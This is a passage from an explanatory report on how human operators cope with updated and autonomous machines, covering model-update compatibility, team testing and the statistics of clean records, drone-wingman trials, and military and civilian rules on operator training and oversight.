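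The payments made new mistakes very expensive. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, which is less than a single wrong acceptance cost. The result therefore applies best to jobs where a mistake is much worse than a delay. But workers found out after every object whether they had chosen well, which would have helped them adjust. A drone operator may never learn that the detector missed a hiker, so relearning on the job could take much longer.

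### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users can rely on:

*compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right*

In the 1,000-case example, the score is 740 ÷ 800, or 92.5 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means that the update introduces no new errors. The paper also defines compatibility for a particular user, which ignores new errors in cases where that user would not have trusted the model. A service that knows its operators' habits could use this measure to find the new errors they are most likely to miss.

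Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of ordinary updates by training models on 200 records and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The models trained on 5,000 records were more accurate, but their compatibility with the earlier models ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so routine updates may be more compatible than these.

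More recently, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small, openly available language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The table shows the change in accuracy and the share of previously right answers that the new version got wrong (100 per cent minus compatibility).

| Update | Multiple choice: accuracy change (points) | Multiple choice: right answers lost | School maths: accuracy change (points) | School maths: right answers lost |
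|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On the multiple-choice test, every new version got wrong about a quarter or more of the questions the old version had got right, even when average accuracy hardly changed. Some of this is luck, because the old versions got fewer than half of these questions right and a new version can easily miss a question that the old one guessed correctly. In school maths, where the Qwen models were already strong, they lost few right answers. Current frontier models are far more capable than any of these, so the percentages don't apply to them, but the test shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to individual cases.

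Sheng and Lu found that, on multiple-choice questions, an updated model's new mistakes often appeared where the old version was already unsure. The link was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming. A habit of checking low-confidence answers would therefore catch only some of the new mistakes.

### Penalising new errors

A developer can reduce the problem while training the new version. Training normally penalises every mistake in the same way, whatever the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty:

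*total penalty = penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right*

The number λ is the weight the developer gives to avoiding new errors. In the paper's tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a high one could make the model noticeably less accurate.

This can be a good trade for a team. Suppose the extra penalty in the 1,000-case example cuts the new errors from 60 to 20 but also lowers the number of cases the model gets right from 850 to 840. The team then gets 960 cases right instead of 920 without operator retraining, and 984 instead of 985 with full retraining.

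Researchers are still developing such methods. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that a slight shift in the boundary between two categories can turn even a confident right answer into a wrong one, and tries to keep the boundary away from such answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) restricts the change much more, by keeping the same model for answers and training the system only on when to withhold one. That kind of update is easier for an operator to handle because the machine never replaces a familiar right answer with a new wrong one. It may decline to answer cases it used to get right, but the operator can see when this happens.

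The drone service probably buys its detector and can't choose how the supplier trains it, but it can use the contract to set a limit on new errors.

### Release notes that show what changed

A useful update note would tell operators that version 5 no longer labels sheep as people at dusk but now misses people lying in heather, and would include pictures of both. Reporting only that version 5 is "5 points more accurate" doesn't help an operator decide which images to check.

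In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found that the choice of examples matters when people assess an updated agent. In their experiment, 280 people watched a software agent cross a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The researchers then offered most of them an updated agent, warning that it could be better or worse. One group saw the old and new agents side by side on the grid where they had just made corrections, and another saw them on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

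When the update made the agent worse overall, 72.7 per cent of the people who saw the greatest difference chose the better version, compared with only 42.0 per cent of those who saw the familiar grid. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so a supplier would not have detected the problem by asking users whether they liked them.

The researchers could easily pick the most revealing example in this game because they could score every move. To do the same, the drone service would need recorded images with known answers. Participants also made a simple choice between versions, without working a shift or handling an emergency. None of these experiments followed trained crews through an update in real work, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

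### When to retrain, and whom to requalify

The service needs to decide in advance which changes will trigger training, because after a release there will be pressure to carry on as usual. It could run both versions on the same recorded images, sorted by terrain and light, and use rules such as these:

| What the service finds | What it does before operators use the new version |
|---|---|
| No new errors in any kind of terrain | Sends a notice |
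| New errors in one kind of terrain | Shows operators examples and has them practise there |
| A rule taught in the course is now false | Retrains operators and tests them again |
| Operators take longer to help a drone | Recalculates how many drones each may supervise |

Finding no new errors in a small test is weak evidence that an update is safe to use without retraining. If the new version gets right all 300 woodland images in a test set that the old version also got right, the service can be about 95 per cent confident that the new version fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such images. To have the same confidence for each of ten kinds of terrain, it needs 3,000 images.

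The triggers should also cover changes to other parts of the system. *RAGFlip* (2026), for example, shows that when engineers replace only the document-retrieval component of a question-answering system, the system fails on some questions it previously answered correctly. A new camera or a different confidence threshold could cause similar problems for the drone operator.

When training is necessary, the service can require operators to qualify on each version, so that an operator who has passed on version 4 needs a further test for version 5. The test has to concentrate on what changed. If the service instead used a random sample of 40 from the 1,000 cases, with a pass mark of 36, an operator who had never heard of the update would be right 92 per cent of the time and would pass about four times out of five.

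The two versions differ only in the 60 new errors and the 110 improvements, 170 cases in total. On a test of those cases, the same operator would be right 58 per cent of the time and would almost certainly fail, while a fully retrained operator would be right 96 per cent of the time. A short test on the changed cases is therefore a better check of retraining than a long test on all cases.

### Releasing in stages, and going back

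Before releasing the new version to operators, the service can run it alongside the old one during real searches without showing its results. For a yes-or-no judgement such as "person" or "not a person", each disagreement means exactly one version is wrong. A reviewer would then need to look at the disagreements, 170 in every 1,000 cases, to find every judgement that had changed.

The service could then give the new version to one crew and check that crew's results before giving it to the others. It should keep all of an operator's drones on the same version, since someone supervising two versions has to remember two sets of weaknesses. Crews on different versions also need to say which version they are using when they hand over a search.

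Rollback, which means restoring the old version, is a good safeguard if it happens quickly. Once operators have learned the new version, going back is another update for them to learn. In the 1,000-case example, fully retrained operators who got the old model back would accept its answers in the 110 cases that only the new one gets right. The team would get 875 cases right, fewer than the 920 it got right when the new model arrived without training. Operators would probably remember some of what they knew about the old version, but the service should still plan a refresher.

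Another possibility is to keep both versions and send only risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 per cent of cases, judging risk by how differently the two versions behaved. In three tests, this corrected 27 to 31 per cent of the new errors. But it also lost some of the new version's improvements, and overall accuracy clearly rose in only one test.

### Agreeing changes in advance

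A medical device manufacturer may normally need new authorisation from regulators before making a significant change to a device's software. If it describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies, it can make them without applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US regulator's guidance for devices with AI, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. IMDRF, an international group of regulators, set out similar principles in August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Under these principles, changes have to stay within the device's original purpose. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and needs a way to prevent the release of changes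 that don't meet them. The plan also covers how the manufacturer will inform or train users "as needed".

Much depends on who decides what is needed. If a plan's only criterion were average accuracy, the new model in the 1,000-case example would pass, even though the team using it could drop from 980 correct cases to 920. A manufacturer could prevent this by also requiring a minimum compatibility score and a test of users working with the new version.

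The American guidance is final, but Knobbe, a law firm, points out that such guidance isn't legally enforceable. A 2022 US law does explicitly authorise the plans themselves, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The approach to generative AI, which produces text or images, is less settled. FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use it, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 replies with widely differing advice.

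### When updates outrun training

Training for every update takes operators away from their work, and if a supplier releases a new version every few weeks, they may not have time to finish one course before the next begins. Some updates, like Tesla's in 2023, come with no training.

The problem should shrink as models improve, because a model can't make more new errors than total errors. If the new model in the example were right on 990 cases, the team would get at least 970 right even without retraining. The main problem would then be operators who kept overruling the model. On the old model's 200 weak cases, they would get 180 right, while the new model alone would get at least 190 right. Training would have to teach operators to stop overruling the model but keep watching for the ten cases it still gets wrong.

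There is a strong case for fewer updates to less accurate models. With the original update in the example, the team loses 60 cases per 1,000 until operators have relearned the model, and gains only five per 1,000 afterwards. If relearning takes a month, the team needs another 12 months to make up the loss. If another version arrives before then, the service would probably have done better to skip this one and train its crews once. The service could bar changes to the detector during the busiest months and ask the supplier to deliver security fixes separately.

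Some updates can't wait for crews to be retrained, for instance because the old version has a dangerous fault. The service then has to narrow the operating envelope until its crews have trained on the new version. Suppose that all 60 new errors fall among 150 woodland cases that the old model used to get right. The service could ground the drones in woodland, or tell operators to judge every woodland sighting themselves. Under the second rule, operators would get 135 of those 150 cases right instead of 90, and the team would get 965 cases right overall without further training.

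But the rule also raises the number of cases operators judge alone from 200 to 350. They will need more time per drone, so the service should also assign each operator fewer drones. It should lift both restrictions only for operators who have passed the test on the changed cases.

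## How can the machine, the concept and the crew be tested together?

A test on recorded images can show that an operator knows a new detector's weaknesses, but not how the same operator will do with three drones in the air, a team leader on the radio and a detector that starts to fail in fog. The machine and the operator can each pass their own test and still fail together, because each changes what the other has to deal with.

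Suppose the invented search service is choosing between two detectors and runs both on an hour of recorded images with 100 people in them. Detector A marks 95 of the people, along with 400 boulders and sheep. Detector B marks 88 of the people and 60 other things. A marks more people, but an operator needs 12 seconds to check each mark and so can check only 300 in an hour. A produces 495 marks, so if they come in random order, the operator will get to only about 58 of the people. B produces 148 marks, which take about half an hour to check, so the operator will get to all 88 people it marked.

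### What to measure

A trial of the whole team needs several measures, because a crew can do well on one by doing badly on another. The table shows invented results for 240 encounters, or occasions when the team could have gone wrong. The drone was performing well in 200 of them, and the testers had staged a failure in the other 40.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Staged failures that nobody corrected in time | 6 of 40 (15%) |
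| Needless interventions | Times the operator took over from a drone that was coping | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Response time | From the first sign of trouble to the end of the operator's action | Median 35 seconds; slowest tenth over 65 |
| Match between reliance and reliability | Share of the detector's answers accepted, compared with the share that were right | Moorland: 92% accepted, 94% right. Woodland: 88% accepted, 55% right |
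| Workload | Share of the time the operator was busy, plus the operator's own rating | 78% busy |

An operator who stops every drone at the first hesitation will miss no failures, but the drones will search very little ground. The median response is well within the minute that a drone can hold a safe position, but the slowest tenth of responses are not. The reliance figures show a problem in woodland that an average over all terrain would partly hide. Matching percentages aren't enough, so the testers also have to score right and wrong answers separately, as with training courses.

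Low workload can be a bad sign if the operator is saving time by skipping checks. To find out, testers can freeze the simulation, blank the screens, and ask the operator where each drone is and what it will do next.

The testers should also run the same scenarios with the machine alone and with people alone. Mozannar and colleagues needed both comparisons to see that their traffic-light model did not help untrained people.

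### From the meeting room to the mountain

It makes sense to start with a walk-through, the cheapest kind of trial. Operators, designers and managers go through the written scenarios and establish at each step who acts, what that person can see at that moment, and what happens if nobody answers. In an afternoon, they might find that no one is responsible for a drone that signals for help during a shift change. But people in a meeting can only describe what they think they would do, and they may act differently in practice.

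The next stage is a simulator test with operators who have the same experience, training and shift lengths as the people who will do the job. Designers make poor substitutes because they know too much about the machine. The simulator should run the actual learned model, since a scripted imitation will fail only in ways the scriptwriter thought of. Crews also need to reach the training standard before testing begins, or the results will be as hard to interpret as those of the 2006 Patriot test.

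Once crews can handle normal work, the testers cut a radio link, send false sightings, remove a crew member or start a session at the end of a night shift. Some failures should be ones the crew has never practised. The testers should also reproduce all the side effects of each fault, which Boeing left out when it tested pilots' reactions to a moving stabiliser.

Limited field use then adds real weather and terrain. The service might begin with two drones per operator, in daylight, on open moorland, with a second person who can stop everything. The testers should count every time that person steps in as a failure of the team, because the team won't have that person later.

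After that, the service keeps collecting the same measures during real searches and decides in advance which results will require a return to an earlier stage. For example, it goes back to the simulator if a label is confusing, and repeats the walk-through if nobody is responsible for a task. Missed failures are the hardest to count during real searches because no one knows about them at the time, so when a walker finds the missing hiker, somebody should check whether a drone had already flown over the spot.

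### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the team has a probability *p* of failing in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

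If no failures occur in n test encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 encounters without a failure, the service can claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent, but no lower. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, it would need 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the service would need about 474 encounters, instead of 300, to support the 1 per cent figure.

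Encounters with the same crew are rarely independent, though. A crew that misreads a warning once will probably misread it again. If ten crews have 30 encounters each, statisticians can allow for the similarity by reducing the number of trials:

*effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of encounters per crew, and ρ measures how alike a crew's encounters are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes 300 encounters equivalent to about 77 independent ones and raises the upper bound to 3.9 per cent. If each crew either always succeeded or always failed, the service would have only ten independent trials, and the bound would be about 26 per cent. Testing more crews is therefore usually better than testing the same crews for longer.

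The bound also applies only to the machine, staffing, training and mix of conditions in the trial, so a month without failures on moorland in June is very weak evidence about performance in woodland in November.

### Staging the failures

A long clean record may also contain no failures for the operator to catch. If the detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 encounters, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 encounters will include no such failure. The trial would still show that the operator didn't make a working machine perform worse, but not whether the operator can help when it fails. Waiting for 30 natural failures would take about 30,000 encounters, or 1,500 hours at 20 an hour, so the testers have to stage failures instead.

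Staging frequent failures in a trial changes how people watch for them. In a 2005 experiment in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools, but when only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that many such misses disappeared if people could correct a hasty answer, so the size of the effect depends on the task. Still, a trial full of staged failures will probably make operators look more vigilant than they will be at work. It may also make them jumpy, so that they intervene needlessly more often than they would at work.

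One option is to run the trial at two rates of staged failure. Suppose operators miss 10 per cent of failures when failures are staged in one encounter in five, but 22 per cent when they are staged in one in 50. If real failures come once in 1,000 encounters, the service should assume that operators will miss at least 22 per cent of them. The lower-rate trial is slow, because at 20 encounters an hour, staging 40 failures takes 100 hours of operators' time.

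Another way is to stage failures during real work, as airports do when software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The drone service could slip a recorded picture of a hidden person among the images its detector has marked as empty. The screen would have to reveal the test as soon as the operator responded, before anyone sent out a rescue party.

### A framework for spacecraft

Developers of learned autonomy have begun to publish test sequences of this kind, though these cover the machine in much more detail than the people. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which nobody trusts a system enough to test it extensively, so it never earns that trust. The framework starts with simple simulations and moves to more detailed ones. Engineers then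 run the software on the spacecraft's own processor, add real sensors and motors, and sometimes imitate the spacecraft's motion with robotic arms before flight.

At each stage of testing, the machine's decisions have to affect what happens next. Engineers often test spacecraft software on pre-recorded data, which can show that the code runs but not where its choices would lead. Likewise, an operator watching a recording can't find out that a correction made things worse.

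The framework also includes human-in-the-loop testbeds, which are simulators where people work with the autonomy. Early in development, designers use them to try out displays, limits on what the machine may decide and ways of handing over authority, while measuring operators' situation awareness and workload. Later, operators can train in the same testbed and learn how the machine normally behaves and where its limits are. Sharing the testbed lets designers apply what they learn about operators' mistakes directly to the training course, but the simulator's errors may also carry over into the course.

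Hobbs and colleagues then report a real flight. A neural network chose where a small satellite should point its sensor, while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The developers had trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Before the flight they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the processor and eight with added hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the pointing calculations and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had suggested.

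The case study reports results for the machine but no human-in-the-loop test. About 1,250 seconds into its flight data, the satellite stopped pointing where its mission required. A separate monitoring program had predicted the decline from about 900 seconds, which would have given an operator nearly six minutes' warning. But the network was correctly turning away to avoid the Sun. An operator who saw only that performance was falling might have taken over and turned the sensor back. A trial with people would show whether the warning leads to better decisions or more needless interventions.

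### Dogfights with a safety pilot

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme applied learned control to a much more dangerous task, dogfighting. In 2020 a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. It often won with head-on gun attacks, which the rules for real training flights forbid, so its behaviour would have had to change before anyone could safely fly against it.

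In December 2022, software trained by machine learning began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could switch the software off. In September 2023, it flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights, but officials did not say who won.

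That is an impressive result for the software, but the small number of flights limits what it shows about reliability. DARPA counted 21 test flights, and even if all of them had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of software over those flights, so they did not all test the same machine.

A safety pilot's job also differs from the combat job DARPA had in mind, in which the pilot manages the wider battle while the software flies. Another part of the programme came closer to testing that job. Pilots sat in the back of an L-29 training jet while sensors recorded their physical reactions, which researchers used as clues to their trust. The software seemed to these pilots to be flying the jet, but a safety pilot in front was carrying out its commands by hand. This method lets researchers study a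 crew before the machine is safe enough to fly itself, although heart rate and eye movements are indirect evidence of whether someone would step in at the right moment.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is developing a machine, its operating concept and its crews at the same time. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with fighters and take orders from the fighters' pilots. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It calls them semi-autonomous, a term that doesn't specify how much of their behaviour is learned.

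*Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a 2022 report by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute. Penney argued that the value of drone wingmen in combat would depend mainly on how well they teamed with people, more than on their weapons and sensors. She wanted operators involved from the start and pilots' workload kept manageable.

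The Air Force has since given the operators their own unit. *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (Abordo, 2025) dates its formal activation to 5 June 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Its job is to write the first tactics and procedures while engineers can still change the aircraft, and neither Bainbridge's plant operators nor the Patriot crews had a comparable opportunity.

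#### What the unit did in 2026

In April the unit flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The unit's own airmen ran every sortie, without engineers or test pilots at the controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. They used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start take-offs and send new orders in flight. Anduril said a handful of maintainers with a few days' training could look after the aircraft. These are useful findings about crew roles on the ground, though the training figure comes from the manufacturer.

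A crew trial can't replace tests of the machine, as an accident the same month showed. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed in May with new software.

From 20 to 24 July the unit held an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and UK Defence Journal confirms that both types took part. The aircraft flew alongside crewed fighters, and the unit practised working from a small base. The main goal was to build "the foundational tactics, techniques and procedures" for using the aircraft (quoted in AIN, *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*, 2026). The Air Force did not say which tactics worked. The first YFQ-44A came off Anduril's production line in Ohio three days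 after the exercise ended (Stassis, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, 2026).

In September CCAs were already flying alongside crewed fighters, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, still described real teaming trials as on the horizon. A flight in October came closer to real teaming because the pilot of an F-22 gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A in the air (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The year before, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to control an older drone standing in for a CCA. In November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

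By late 2026 there was good public evidence that ordinary airmen could operate the aircraft, that a fighter pilot could direct one in flight and that several of the aircraft could fly together. None of these accounts includes figures for how often crews missed failures or intervened needlessly, how quickly they responded or how heavy their workload was. The Air Force may well have such figures and keep them secret. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how safely a crew would handle a drone that misidentified an aircraft.

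#### The pilot's mental load

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the pilot's side of the problem remains unsolved. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, and that once all the drones and sensors were connected, "we risk drowning people in the data". He wanted the pilot's decisions to become "largely intuitive" and crews to make their mistakes in simulation before anyone's life was at stake.

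This is an official's judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the uncertainty about fan-out. The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs one pilot will direct, and past proposals range from three to eight. Suppose each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 15 seconds. Three drones would take 38 per cent of the pilot's time, and eight would take all of it, leaving no time to fly the fighter.

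A simpler display would help if it cut the time per decision, but it could also hide the one fact that should make a pilot doubt the drone. The crew of USS Gettysburg had too little information about their faulty equipment, and a simpler display would not have saved the jet. Cropsey also wants faster decisions. A simulator trial could compare displays with three, five and eight drones, and would have to measure both missed failures and decision time.

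The production schedule makes such trials urgent. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter programmes, argued in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) that an "85% solution" in use today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. He has a point, since operators discover things in the field that designers did not predict, and engineers can change software and displays after production starts. But the missing 15 per cent may consist of degraded modes, which are easy to postpone because a demonstration can succeed without them.

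The next chance to learn more is Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Florida that will be the CCAs' first with a large mixed force. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two aircraft of each type had flown there from Nevada by 3 December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that he hoped such exercises would build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A in 2024, similarly argued that people have to build up a basis for trust over time (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

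These are hopes, and whether more trust would be good depends on how reliable the drones turn out to be. If all four work perfectly, pilots will probably trust them more but learn little about how they fail. The unit could learn more by having a drone drop its link or report a friendly aircraft as hostile in a few simulated engagements, without warning the pilots, and counting how many pilots notice.

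## What do the rules require, and how much safety can be credited to a trained operator?

The airmen writing procedures for the drone wingmen are starting early on something that American policy requires for any such weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, tells the armed services to develop the operating concept and the training along with the weapon. Civilian regulators have four comparable sets of rules:

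- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aviation.
- The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method that aviation authorities in Europe and elsewhere accept for judging riskier drone flights.
- The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drawn up a code for autonomous cargo ships, the MASS Code.
- The EU's AI Act regulates AI in uses that it classes as high-risk.

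| Rules | Operating concept | Training | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, and the services certify it | The services, plus senior officials for some weapons | Within the Pentagon, but it isn't a law |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Yes, adapted to the AI | Aviation authorities, when they approve a system | No |
| SORA | Yes, as a description of the operation | Yes, with stronger proof as the risk rises | The national aviation authority | EU law requires a risk assessment, and SORA is one accepted method |
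| MASS Code | Yes, with an operating envelope | Yes, including for remote operators | The state where the ship is registered | Not yet |
| EU AI Act | In part, through the intended purpose and instructions for use | Yes, for the people who oversee the system | Mostly the provider, subject to inspection | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What the Pentagon asks for

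The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further help from an operator, from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. For both kinds, the service developing the weapon must produce "employment concepts", tactics and training, and certify that its operators have completed the training. It must also review the training periodically so that crews understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

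Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials check that the design and the concept of employment together account for the risk to anyone or anything that isn't a target. At the second, they check that the displays, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. If reviewers take that wording seriously, a developer can't assume that operators will respond correctly, the way Boeing assumed pilots would. But the directive sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how many crews must take part in the demonstration, how tired they should be or what share of failures they may miss.

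Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis, the systems behind the shootdowns over Iraq and the Red Sea, appear to fit that description. A new weapon of the same kind could therefore enter service without the review, although its crews would still need certified training. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon for other purposes without approval, but using it in airspace full of friendly aircraft, the change that made Patriot so dangerous in 2003, would probably not count as another purpose.

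The rules also have no clause requiring crews to be retrained when a weapon's model is retrained, so that depends on the periodic review of training. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Developers also have to test later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, and to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. These requirements mostly protect against faults in the new version.

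The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but everyday compliance may be a bigger problem. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Neither finding shows that any crew lacks training, but an office with so few staff is unlikely to detect a crew that does.

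The directive's text may also have changed. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and can't do. This may be a useful grounding, but it can't replace practice with a particular weapon.

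Congress may turn part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase. The bill doesn't specify what that judgement involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so a crew that approves every recommendation within two seconds might still comply. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. This could improve safety more than the judgement requirement, because outsiders waited a year for even a redacted account of the Gettysburg shootdown.

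The directive's training duties apply only to weapon systems, so the definition of a weapon also matters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile, even though the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be making the lethal decision. The paper recommends that the definition cover that software. The directive arguably covers some of it already, because it lists finding and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. But if a military service treats its targeting software as an office tool, the directive doesn't require anyone to certify that the people using it know where it fails.

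### What civilian regulators ask for

European law requires a risk assessment for all but simple, low-risk drone flights, and the assessment must cover the crew's roles, training and recent experience. Under SORA, the drone's operator describes the planned flights, then scores the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, the scores give a level from I to VI, which determines how much proof each safety measure needs. For crew training, the operator's own declaration is enough at low levels, while at high levels an independent body checks both the syllabus and the crew's competence.

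This is a sensible way to treat a trained operator, because the more a flight depends on the crew, the less the authority has to accept without evidence. The operating concept also directly affects the result, since a flight over empty moorland scores lower than the same flight over a town. The invented mountain rescue service might not have to do any of this, because EU aviation law excludes search and rescue flights carried out for a public authority unless the country chooses to include them.

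EASA's guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers who follow it list the system's intended users, describe who does which task, and define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Organisations should also adapt their training and licences to the AI. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA proposed a first set of formal specifications in late 2025.

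At sea, the MASS Code calls for a concept of operations and an operating envelope for each ship. A human master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from an office ashore. IMO planned to adopt the code as voluntary in May 2026 and bring a mandatory version into force in 2032. Until then, training is a weak point. The international convention on seafarers' qualifications covers only people who serve on board, so each country has to decide what a remote operator must learn.

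The AI Act covers the overseer in the most detail. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an operator who sees a mistake but needs a manager's permission to act on it adds little safety. Requiring awareness of automation bias offers weaker protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias persists after training.

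These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and emergency dispatch, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Act excludes military systems. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment, because lawmakers have to work the Act's requirements into the rules for each sector.

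None of these rules sets a limit on how many failures an operator may miss. Engineers who want to count a trained operator as a safety measure therefore have to decide for themselves how much safety to credit to that operator.

### Where training ranks among safety measures

Directive 3000.09 sends weapon developers to MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, which ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Applied to a search drone that might hit a power line, the order looks like this:

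1. Remove the hazard through the choice of design, for instance with a drone that can't enter areas with wires.
2. Change the design to lower the risk, perhaps with a lighter, slower drone.
3. Add a safety device, such as automatic avoidance.
4. Add a warning.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

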